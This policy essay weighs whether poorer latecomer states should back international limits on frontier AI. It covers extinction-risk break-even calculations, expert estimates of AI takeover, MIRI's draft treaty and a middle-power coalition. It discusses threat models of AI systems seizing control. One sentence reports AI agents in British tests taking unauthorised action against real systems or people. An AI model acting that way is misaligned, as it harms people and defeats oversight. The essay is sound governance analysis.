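The break-even risks mean little unless compared with the actual danger. One of the most alarming recent estimates comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and later led the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He considers it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the takeover he describes, AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, though humanity would not necessarily go extinct.

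A few days later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. A 10 per cent risk is almost ten times what the poorer state should accept for a 4 per cent gain.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sounds much calmer. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They relied only on Anthropic's report, which they did not think came close to ruling out misalignment. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in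 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Christiano and METR do not necessarily disagree. METR assessed models that existed in July 2026, while Christiano is worried about models that companies might build by 2029. A government considering a red line should care mostly about the later models, since a rule could still affect whether anyone builds them.

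Other experts' estimates fall between these positions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one from September. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, though it was 10 per cent for one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI has advanced a great deal since that survey.

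### The part of the risk that a choice adds

Nearly all these figures describe the total risk, but the *p* in the formula is only the part that a particular choice adds. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 per cent if the race continues and still 12 per cent if governments agree on a halt, because some companies would cheat. Continuing the race then adds 8 percentage points, and a government should compare that increase with its break-even risk.

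The other 12 points, the risk that remains under a halt, matter slightly because people may not live to enjoy the gain. If this remaining risk is *r*, the break-even risk is multiplied by (1 − *r*). With *r* at 12 per cent, the poorer state's break-even risk for a 4 per cent gain falls from 1.05 per cent to 0.92 per cent.

Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds also covers the total risk, so it does not show how much of that risk a halt would remove. He hopes governments will halt AI development, but according to Wells, he thinks the risk would stay "exceptionally high" even if they did. Someone who expected disaster either way would have less reason to support a halt than someone with a lower estimate who thought a halt would work.

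The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring the added risk. In May and June, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave one estimate for a world where AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant, and another for a world where it rapidly comes to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

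| Median expert forecast of a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

Rapid progress adds 4 percentage points to the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, but many people might survive it. If it killed between a tenth of humanity and everyone, rapid progress would add between 0.4 and 4 points to an average person's chance of dying in it. Jones's model can use this range because it treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people.

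For a 4 per cent gain, the break-even risks of 0.65 and 1.05 per cent both fall within the range of forecasts, so the forecasts don't show whether either country should accept rapid progress. Both should accept it if it would double consumption, but the poor country should refuse if its gain would be only the 0.6 points that depend on better models.

These comparisons are loose because the panel did not forecast the effect of a treaty and its question did not single out loss of control. They also apply only to what a state should want the world to do, since a single latecomer's own decision hardly changes the probability.

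### Waiting for a safer version

A halt might postpone a gain instead of cancelling it. Suppose ten years of research would make it possible to have the same AI with no danger. A country that waits loses ten years of higher consumption and then gets the gain anyway, so it should accept much less risk to have it now:

*Break-even risk when waiting is possible = (1 − e^(−dT)) × ordinary break-even risk*

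Here *T* is the wait in years and *d* is the yearly discount rate. For a ten-year wait and a 4 per cent gain, the poorer state's break-even risk falls from 1.05 per cent to 0.27 per cent if its discount rate is 3 per cent. It falls to 0.10 per cent if the rate is 1 per cent, and to 0.66 per cent if the rate is 10 per cent.

Time preference therefore matters a good deal in deciding whether to wait. A finance minister in a poor country can't justify a high rate of time preference just by pointing out that the government pays 10 per cent interest on its debt. Lenders charge that much partly because they fear they won't be repaid, and that fear has no bearing on how much a Nigerian's life in 2050 matters.

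If the gain is permanent, counting future generations doesn't change the break-even risk. People in 2200 would share the gain, but extinction would prevent them from ever living, so including them increases the expected benefit and the expected loss in the same proportion.

The result changes if people would have become richer without the AI system. In a second model, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year anyway, and considers AI that makes it infinite at once. With risk aversion of 2, society should accept a 7.1 per cent risk of extinction to get this AI. The figure drops to 3.1 per cent when he gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate (before allowing for deaths) from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. It approaches zero as the future comes to count fully, because society would then be risking an unlimited number of years for a limited improvement.

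A poor state that expects to grow quickly without frontier AI has a similar reason to be patient. A government might also think that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it would end every language, family and tradition. Jones acknowledges that many people hold this view and that it would justify accepting less risk than his models suggest.

### Do people with shorter lives have less to lose?

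In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a different argument for accepting danger. He points out that about 170,000 people already die each day, and that a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He compares building one to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase the expected length of people's lives so long as the chance of immediate extinction was below

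*1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%*

If treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Both figures are far higher than those for a 4 per cent rise in consumption, because Bostrom compares years of life gained with years of life lost.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose and more to gain, and some of them cannot wait. He says the average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich one, because poor countries' younger populations do not fully make up for their lower life expectancy. Anyone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off therefore has a further reason to want superintelligence sooner.

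The difference between countries is small in his simplest model, even if people have 35 years left in a poor country and 45 in a rich one. If the treatments offer a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk is 97.5 per cent for the poor country and 96.8 per cent for the rich one. If they add only 20 years, the limits are 36 and 31 per cent.

These figures also assume that the treatments reach everyone. If people in the poor country had only a one-in-four chance of getting those 20 years, they would gain five years on average, and their limit would fall to 12.5 per cent, well below the rich country's. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but his paper doesn't examine this, which may be the most important part of the question for Nigeria.

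Even Bostrom recommends delaying the launch of a superintelligence in some cases. When safety research can reduce the danger, the best delay in his models ranges from nothing to a few years, unless the initial danger is very high and research makes slow progress. He favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. If superintelligence would only make lives longer, an impatient person should want to wait, because the extra centuries are far away and the danger is close, but impatience becomes a reason to hurry if it would also make life much better straight away.

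In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive now, and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic complains that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and expects people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. In reply, another participant defends the focus on existing people as one part of a more complex moral view. A government that cares about its citizens' grandchildren would need to consider the other parts too.

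### Deaths from poverty

The strongest argument for a poor state to accept more risk is that better technology could save people who would otherwise die. Suppose a country of 100 million people could use new AI to save 50,000 lives a year. Over 20 years it would save a million people, which equals the country's expected deaths from a 1 per cent chance of extinction. If most of those saved were small children, the years of life gained would match the expected loss sooner, because small children have more years ahead of them than the average citizen.

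Such a government is comparing deaths with deaths, so it does not have to put a monetary value on anyone's life. Jones finds the same thing in his second model. With risk aversion of 2, AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year is worth a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction, or a 29 per cent risk if it also halves the death rate. A person who is already rich gains little from more money but still benefits from another healthy decade. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk rises further, because every later generation would live longer too.

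The expert panel thinks large health gains are possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. Someone with 40 years left who gained ten more could accept a 20 per cent risk of immediate death and still expect to live as long as before. The panel's forecasts for 2050 suggest that rapid progress would add much less risk than that, 4 percentage points.

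But the argument justifies accepting danger only to save lives that nothing safer could save. Existing AI tools, bed nets and vaccines can prevent many deaths during a halt. The argument therefore applies mainly to lives that depend on medical discoveries only a more capable model could make in time, such as the better malaria vaccine imagined earlier.

### Deciding without knowing the odds

A government would be wrong to ignore the experts because they disagree so widely, even if it mostly sides with the optimists. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that continuing the race adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the race adds 20 points. The average is about 2.1 points, twice the poorer state's break-even risk for a 4 per cent gain.

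The same reasoning applies to unlikely benefits, though. For the poorer state, a 10 per cent chance that AI would permanently double consumption justifies an extinction risk of about 1.8 per cent. The guesses about danger and growth are both speculative and almost cancel out, so a small change to either could reverse the decision.

When the numbers are this weak, it makes sense to consider which mistake a country could correct. It can end an unnecessary halt after five years and get most of the benefits late, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay using AI until people can make it safer. But nobody can bring back the children who die during the delay either, so a poor state has good reason to want a halt that protects medical research and existing tools.

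### Whose lives, and whose money?

The break-even calculation doesn't have to value a Nigerian's life at less than an American's because the Nigerian earns less, a comparison many people find offensive. A Nigerian government can ask how Nigerians would trade their own safety for living standards, just as a Norwegian government can ask the same about Norwegians. The calculation becomes offensive when someone adds up the results across countries and counts a death in Lagos as a smaller loss than a death in Oslo.

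When the risk is human extinction, whether a state can rationally accept it is hard to separate from whether that state may impose it on others. If Nigeria accepted a 1 per cent risk of extinction, Norwegians would face it too, and the reverse is also true. A government's calculation of what its own people should accept does not give it the right to impose the danger on another country's people.

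A similar problem arises inside each country. Suppose AI raises the poorer state's average consumption by 4 per cent, but city dwellers get 8 per cent and the rural half of the population gets nothing. If everyone started with the same income, the city dwellers should accept a risk of about 2 per cent. The rural half should accept none, although they would die in the same catastrophe.

Even if a poor state can rationally accept more risk than a rich one, a payment from the rich state could bring the two to agree. Suppose that continuing the race would raise consumption by 4 per cent in both countries and add 0.8 per cent to the risk of extinction. By the figures in the first table, the poor state should want to continue and the rich state should want to stop. But about $40 a year for each person in the poor state would be enough to persuade it to stop. The rich state would gain from stopping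 even if it paid about $360 a year for each of its own people, so it could compensate nine people in the poor state for every person in the rich one. The payments would have to last as long as the halt, so the poor state would need some assurance that a later government in the rich state would not end them.

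## Does being exposed give one state a reason to support a red line?

Nigeria's government could decide that a halt to frontier AI would be well worth the sacrifices and still refuse to make any itself, reasoning that the halt will succeed or fail whatever Nigeria does.

Economists would call safety from extinction a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. If the frontier powers stop, people in Lagos are safer whether or not Nigeria signs an agreement. A state that enjoys such a benefit while others make the sacrifices is a free rider, though it may be just as worried as they are.

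### One state and fifty

In the poorer state from the break-even example, people value a year of life at 3.7 years of their own consumption. If a proposed rule would permanently cost that state 0.5 per cent of its consumption, the rule is worth the cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.14 percentage points (0.5 divided by 3.7).

Suppose the state's own participation lowers the chance by only 0.01 points. For someone living on $4,000 a year, that is worth about $1.50 a year, while the rule costs $20, so the state should decline. If fifty states like it take part and each lowers the chance by 0.01 points, the benefit to that person rises to about $75 a year, which is more than the rule costs.

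| States taking part | Fall in the chance of extinction | Value to each state (share of consumption) | Cost to each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 points | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 0.14 points | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 1.85% | 0.5% |

Every participant gains once 14 states take part, and with 50 the benefit is nearly four times the cost. But the last state to decide faces the same choice as the first. It already gets the 0.49 points of safety that the other 49 pay for, and taking part would add only 0.01 points at a cost of 0.5 per cent of its consumption. If all 50 governments reason like this, none takes part, and each country is worse off than if all had, by the equivalent of 1.35 per cent of its consumption.

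The figures are invented, and 0.01 points is probably far too much influence for a small state with no AI industry. But some rules would cost much less. A ban on self-replicating AI, for example, would require Nigeria to give up almost nothing today, so even a tiny influence could justify signing it. Free riding is a bigger problem for rules that limit chips or training, and for funding and staffing any rule.

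Negotiators could make participation more attractive by writing the agreement so that it takes effect only when fifty states have signed. A state that signs then gives up nothing unless enough others sign too, and the fiftieth state to sign gets the whole 0.5 points in return for its 0.5 per cent. This works less well if eighty states could sign, because each can hope that fifty others will sign without it.

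They could also withhold benefits, such as trade or chips, from outsiders. In the example, a loss worth more than about 0.46 per cent of consumption would be enough to make the state join. Its signature would then be poor evidence that it shared an interest in the rule, since it might have signed only to avoid the penalty.

### Why small countries contribute less

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this kind of reasoning to explain why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its smaller NATO allies did. A large country has so much to protect that it buys a lot of defence for itself. This also makes its allies fairly safe, so they gain little by adding more.

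The same could happen with AI. Suppose a monitoring programme would cost $1 billion a year and lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 points. At the value Jones puts on American lives, this reduction is worth about $8 billion a year to the United States, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole programme alone. Norwegians are about as rich as Americans, but there are fewer than six million of them, so the reduction is worth only about $130 million a year to Norway. It is worth about $150 million a year to a poor country of 100 million people who live on $4,000 each. Neither country should pay for the programme by itself, although their people would die in the same catastrophe as Americans. Their economies are too small to justify the expense, and Norway's wealth per head makes little difference.

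The comparison with NATO fails when the contribution is to stop racing. The United States and China could do the most to prevent a loss of control, but they are also the main source of the danger, and by stopping they would give up a chance of supremacy. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a superpower gains from stopping if it fears a loss of control enough. They also present evidence that people around the world increasingly see superintelligence as a risk. A latecomer isn't in the race, so it might achieve more by changing what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about the danger than by restricting its own companies.

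Free riding is also less tempting when everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each family maintains its own stretch of sea wall. The island floods if any stretch is too low, so no family can rely on its neighbours' walls. If one country could ruin a halt by letting a company train a superintelligence there, a state with large data centres would have a strong reason to keep them under control. A state with none is already unlikely to be where a halt fails, and signing an agreement would not make that any less likely.

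### What can latecomers bargain with?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries behind the United States and China therefore have considerable influence, as a group, over how long a halt can last. Most of that influence belongs to the few that could host such a developer, such as France, while Niger has hardly any.

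Even a state that could host banned AI research may be unable to block a halt. MIRI argues elsewhere that a halt can work without every country's agreement if the participating countries control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A government that threatens to host banned research would need to supply the researchers with computers.

The countries that make the hardware have the strongest bargaining position. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies, the biggest of them South Korean, dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. These suppliers could delay a frontier project considerably by refusing to sell. But the threat would weaken within several years if the United States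 and China built their own supply chains, and Taiwan depends on American protection.

Hosting data centres offers a weaker kind of influence. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. It gained access to advanced models but gave up its hope of full technological independence. Sweden, Finland and Canada have cool climates, which reduce the energy data centres need, and Chatham House thinks energy could be the main limit on AI by 2030. A host government can send inspectors into data centres on its territory or, in an emergency, cut their power. It can't do this to the company's data centres elsewhere, though, and the company may build its next one in another country.

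A government can also refuse to let unsafe AI into its market. The European Union is rich enough that losing access to it would hurt a company, but a company could leave most poor countries without much loss. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers commit their public purchasing to one another, mainly to give their own AI industries reliable customers. The same contracts could require safety tests, and a company would find it harder to turn down a joint order from twenty governments than an order from a single country such as Ghana.

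Minerals give states without frontier labs limited leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines much of the world's tantalum, which is used in electronic components, but refusing to export it would hurt phone and car makers as well as AI companies. The AI companies could probably outbid the other buyers for the remaining supply. Votes are the most evenly distributed resource, since Nigeria's counts as much as America's in the UN General Assembly. But the Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments, and the United States and China could negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

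Governments can also offer knowledge. Britain's leading AI lab, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014, yet the country's AI Security Institute still tests frontier models. In July 2026 it reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Good evidence like this might influence American voters and officials who would ignore a British threat.

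### "Apparent bystanders"

Research on preventing an AI catastrophe has concentrated on the United States, China and Europe rather than the Global South. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) give three technical reasons and one diplomatic reason why countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could considerably affect whether anyone builds dangerous AI.

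Companies might train dangerous models in states without frontier labs. When the paper appeared, researchers estimated that only 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough to host an AI supercomputer. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity in India over the following decade. Frontier training now needs much larger sites, so fewer countries can influence it by hosting data centres, but each of them has more influence.

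A second reason concerns the workers who label data and rate a model's answers during training. A contractor for OpenAI reportedly paid labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could make dangerous AI more expensive to build by raising the minimum wage for this work or taxing the contractors. They concede that the leading companies may pay the extra cost. The companies could also move the work to a cheaper country, and Kenya would then lose the jobs without making the world safer.

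Programmers in India or Singapore could also download a powerful open model and train it further into something more dangerous. The paper recommends that governments require a risk assessment from anyone who modifies the most advanced models, and official approval before release if the danger is severe. This proposal is more promising because the government has authority over the programmers. But it requires a competent regulator, which the paper acknowledges many countries lack.

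The diplomatic reason is that developing countries have changed international rules before, for instance on climate and on patents for medicines. They could use this influence to make AI safer or more dangerous. If governments come to see highly capable AI as essential to development, they might press for weaker international rules and relax their own privacy and labour laws to attract AI companies. Abungu, Malonza and Adan therefore want these countries in the negotiations from the start, since a government that has to fight to be included will probably distrust rules the others have drafted.

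The argument is convincing for India, which has data centres, programmers and diplomatic influence. It applies much less to a small, poor country with none of these, although such a country can join a bloc.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

MIRI's researchers have written out their proposed agreement article by article, so a state that might join later can see what it would be signing. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

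Suppose a company in Bengaluru wants to train a medium-sized model for Indian languages. Under the agreement, an inspector from Washington and another from Beijing would both have to approve. The agreement's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medicine, but either the United States or China could veto those exemptions.

Members would also have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored buildings. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep using the chips for existing models. Members would have to ban some research as well, including work on much more efficient training methods. A poor state would keep today's AI under these rules, but its price would probably fall more slowly.

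The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, though they could add others. They would pay the regular budget, much as Olson and Zeckhauser would expect. Amendments would take effect when the council agreed, while members outside the council could only recommend them. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the whole council would have to approve it, so the United States could block a Kenyan request to inspect a data centre in Texas.

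States that refused to join normally couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them seemed to be building a superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The same would apply to a member that cheated or left. A state that was leaving would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

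The drafters defend this arrangement on the grounds that the two countries have most of the relevant technology and that a small council can act quickly. They think nearly all other states would follow once both had joined. They may well be right, but a country that joined because it could not otherwise buy chips would not have shown that it thought the terms were fair. The draft does bind the leading states too, and it would spare latecomers the danger of living under whoever won the race.

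### A coalition without them

Latecomers could also decide not to wait for the United States and China. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* describes the usual alternative as a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins the race to superintelligence. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must also keep control of the system, avoid a hugely destructive war, and then respect its ally's independence when it no longer needs the ally.

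Even an optimist should think it unlikely that all these conditions will be met. Suppose South Korea gives the United States a 60 per cent chance of winning, an 80 per cent chance of then keeping control, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a major war and a 70 per cent chance of respecting Korean independence afterwards. The chance of all four is about 27 per cent.

Chatham House is more favourable to alliances of this kind. It calls the Emirates a valued partner of the United States and "not a vassal state", and thinks alignment can be the most rational choice for a country with serious security threats or little technical capacity. But its advice to keep the option of leaving assumes that the country could still turn elsewhere, which may not be true after one country has built a controlled superintelligence.

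A middle power might still choose the wager, because it cannot stop the race alone. A follow-up proposal by the same researchers therefore calls for a coalition of middle powers. Members would accept limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft and then press everyone else, including the United States and China, to do the same.

| | US–China agreement | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|
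| Who decides at first | The United States and China, each with a veto | Member states, without needing either superpower |
| When it starts | When both superpowers agree | When members have at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population |
| Duties of members | Limits on training and research; large chip clusters under inspection | Similar limits, plus joint penalties against states that cross agreed lines |
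| Treatment of outsiders | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment without special permission | Strict export controls on AI hardware and software; restrictions on buying AI services from them |
| If an outsider continues | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes | Sanctions, then embargoes and complete economic isolation; a claimed right of self-defence in extreme cases |

The starting condition partly solves the free-rider problem, because no country has to confront a superpower until the coalition is fairly strong. It also gives populous countries unusual weight. The European Union and India could roughly meet both parts of the condition by themselves. Without India, the coalition would need several large developing countries to reach 20 per cent of the world's population. Nigeria has about 3 per cent, many times its share of world output, so richer members would need its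 population to help reach the threshold.

The penalties create their own free-rider problem. Every member benefits if an embargo makes the United States stop, but each would prefer that the others lost the trade. The proposal tries to prevent this by having all members escalate together at thresholds agreed in advance. The cost could still be very large, since China or the United States is among the main trading partners of most countries. An embargo that permanently cost the poorer state 5 per cent of its consumption would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.4 percentage points to be worthwhile.

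In an online discussion of the plan, one critic objected that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept huge economic losses to get it. The critic added that the United States could pressure members one at a time until some gave in. A supporter replied that the coalition could heavily penalize members that left, and that even a partial slowdown would give the coalition time to prepare stronger measures. The supporter also thought that a government would be hard to bribe if it expected American superintelligence to end its country's independence even in the best case.

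The reply is plausible for a government that holds this belief firmly, but few seem likely to hold it firmly enough to risk a war. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, and Forethought advises keeping them as leverage. But they are poorly suited to enforcing a limit on AI training, because a government cannot use them gradually and nobody would know exactly which training run was supposed to trigger their use.

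### Are middle powers wasting their effort?

The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks that advocates of AI safety expect too much of middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his case. Implementation of the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious attempt to regulate from outside the frontier, has been delayed repeatedly, and enforcing the Act against American companies is politically risky. International agreements cannot bind a US government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity.

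Leicht also argues that Europe could once set rules for foreign technology companies partly because few politicians elsewhere were paying attention, whereas many now pay attention to AI. Countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption AI causes and get few of the gains, so their bargaining position is getting worse. He thinks it is counterproductive for them to try to restrain frontier development through domestic laws, and that they should focus on how people use AI.

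Schwab and colleagues tested whether this pessimism was justified by examining the rules that twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, Kenya and Nigeria, had adopted or proposed by July 2026. They looked for risk assessments, model evaluations, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had rules or proposals in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were legally binding. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as they covered a system's capabilities.

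These findings support much of Leicht's description but give less support to his advice, because they mostly show what governments have not yet tried. Schwab and colleagues accept that no middle power acting alone can write a treaty that binds the frontier labs. But they think middle powers can build what a treaty would need, such as bodies that test models and channels for reporting incidents, and can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for agreement on global prohibitions. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

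Whether such laws would change a frontier model is uncertain. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. On the first, a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply extra paperwork only where the law demands it. On the second, the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so those measures become the standard everywhere. If the second view is right, European rules already protect Nigerians, who can benefit without a law of their own. A company might still withdraw from a small market that demanded more than Europe did.

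Leicht's objection is much stronger against the coalition's plan to coerce both superpowers than against MIRI's draft, which assumes both have already agreed. Latecomers could reduce the damage from a limited incident by regulating how people use AI, but such rules would do little about a superintelligence that escaped from a lab in California before it went on sale.

### Holding out for better terms

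A government may refuse to sign a red line because it thinks the danger is imaginary, because it is worried but hopes other states will do the work of reducing the danger, or because it wants a better deal. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay, hedge and side with different powers on different issues, which keeps their options open and gives them some influence over the rules. A negotiator could easily mistake these tactics for indifference to the risk.

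A worried state would have good reason to delay signing MIRI's draft. Its best chance to improve the terms is before it joins, because afterwards it would have little say over amendments and would lose its large chip clusters if it left. Waiting is dangerous if AI is advancing quickly, but a state whose signature matters can hope that the frontier powers will make concessions first.

The right offer could help to distinguish these motives. Suppose the rule in the fifty-state example takes effect only if all fifty sign, so no state can free-ride, and the frontier powers offer each state a payment worth 0.2 per cent of its consumption. A government that believes the risk figures should accept, because it would gain safety worth 1.85 per cent of consumption plus the 0.2 per cent payment, at a cost of 0.5 per cent. One that thinks the danger is imaginary should refuse, because it would expect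 to lose 0.3 per cent even after the payment.

If a government accepted the offer, that would therefore be good evidence that it is worried. A refusal would be weaker evidence that it is indifferent, because a worried government might be bluffing to get 0.4 per cent. We would learn nothing from an offer of more than 0.5 per cent, because a worried government and an indifferent one should both accept it.

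Access to AI works much like money in this respect. MIRI's draft would normally let members buy chips, but that is little help to a country that cannot afford them. The frontier powers could guarantee poor members enough cheap computing power to run permitted models in clinics and schools. This should satisfy a government that objected only because it feared for its development. A government that still refused would have to give another reason, such as wanting to build frontier models itself or distrusting the council.

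A government that asks for a share in decisions can reveal more about its motives, depending on what it requests. The right to see inspection reports, or to have an American or Chinese lab inspected, matters a lot to a country that fears a loss of control but much less to one that doesn't, except as a source of trade secrets. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, while other members would get only what it or the council chose to share. A worried latecomer could reasonably refuse to sign until that changed. If a government demanded a veto over limits on its own companies, its motives would be more ambiguous, because it could use the veto to weaken the rule.

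Requests for funding differ in the same way. Money for inspectors and an incident response team is useful mainly to a government that intends to enforce the rule, whereas any government would welcome a general grant. The poorer state may need both, because it would give up some development and take on new work.

A government can also show that it is worried while it is still bargaining. India, for example, could promise not to host research that other countries had banned, and require every data centre on its territory to declare large training runs. The other negotiators would then have good reason to believe that India took the danger seriously, because it would have given up one of the few threats a latecomer has, that of becoming a haven for banned research.

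## How have latecomer states treated other dangers they shared with leading powers?

Poorer and less powerful states have held out for better terms before. China and India did so over the ozone layer, states without nuclear weapons over nuclear proliferation, and most developing countries over climate change. Each time, the countries that had used a technology first wanted others to limit their use of it because it endangered everyone. How the latecomers responded depended on how evenly the harm fell, what they would lose by accepting the limits, and whether they got what they demanded in return.

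### Ozone: everyone exposed, some much more than others

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the layer. In September 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

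Everybody lives under the ozone layer, but it did not thin evenly. *Update on Global Ozone* (Hassler, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports that recent ozone levels are still about 4 per cent below the 1964–1980 average over the northern middle latitudes and 5 per cent below it over the southern middle latitudes, but only 1 per cent below it over the tropics.

Skin colour made the harm even more uneven. People with very dark skin have a particularly low risk of skin cancer from ultraviolet radiation. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* (Neale, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) reports about 30 new cases of melanoma a year per 100,000 people in Oceania, compared with 0.9 in Africa and 0.42 in Asia. But dark skin does not protect the eyes, and stronger ultraviolet radiation would also have caused cataracts and damaged crops and fisheries.

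Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites a government estimate from the time that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had done so. Developing countries did not think the cuts were worth the cost to them, and Sunstein suggests this may be partly because people with darker skin are less likely to get skin cancer.

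Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and production grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Negotiators in the 1980s did not have this result, and any who thought the tropics were safe would have been wrong. A danger's early effects can be a poor guide to its later ones. The same could be true of AI, since a country barely affected by limited incidents could still be destroyed by a global loss of control.

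### Why China and India held out

China and India used few CFCs in the 1980s, but they had more than a third of the world's people, many of whom wanted refrigerators. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). The Montreal Protocol threatened these factories and the businesses that bought from them.

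A spokesman for China's environmental agency admitted that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, because there were so many of them. But he said the call for modernisation was "so irresistible that China will continue to produce these ozone depleting chemicals".

India objected partly on grounds of fairness, because developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. Indian officials also feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes that India could not make. About two-thirds of the country's CFC users were small or informal businesses, and the government was not sure how to find them, let alone help them switch.

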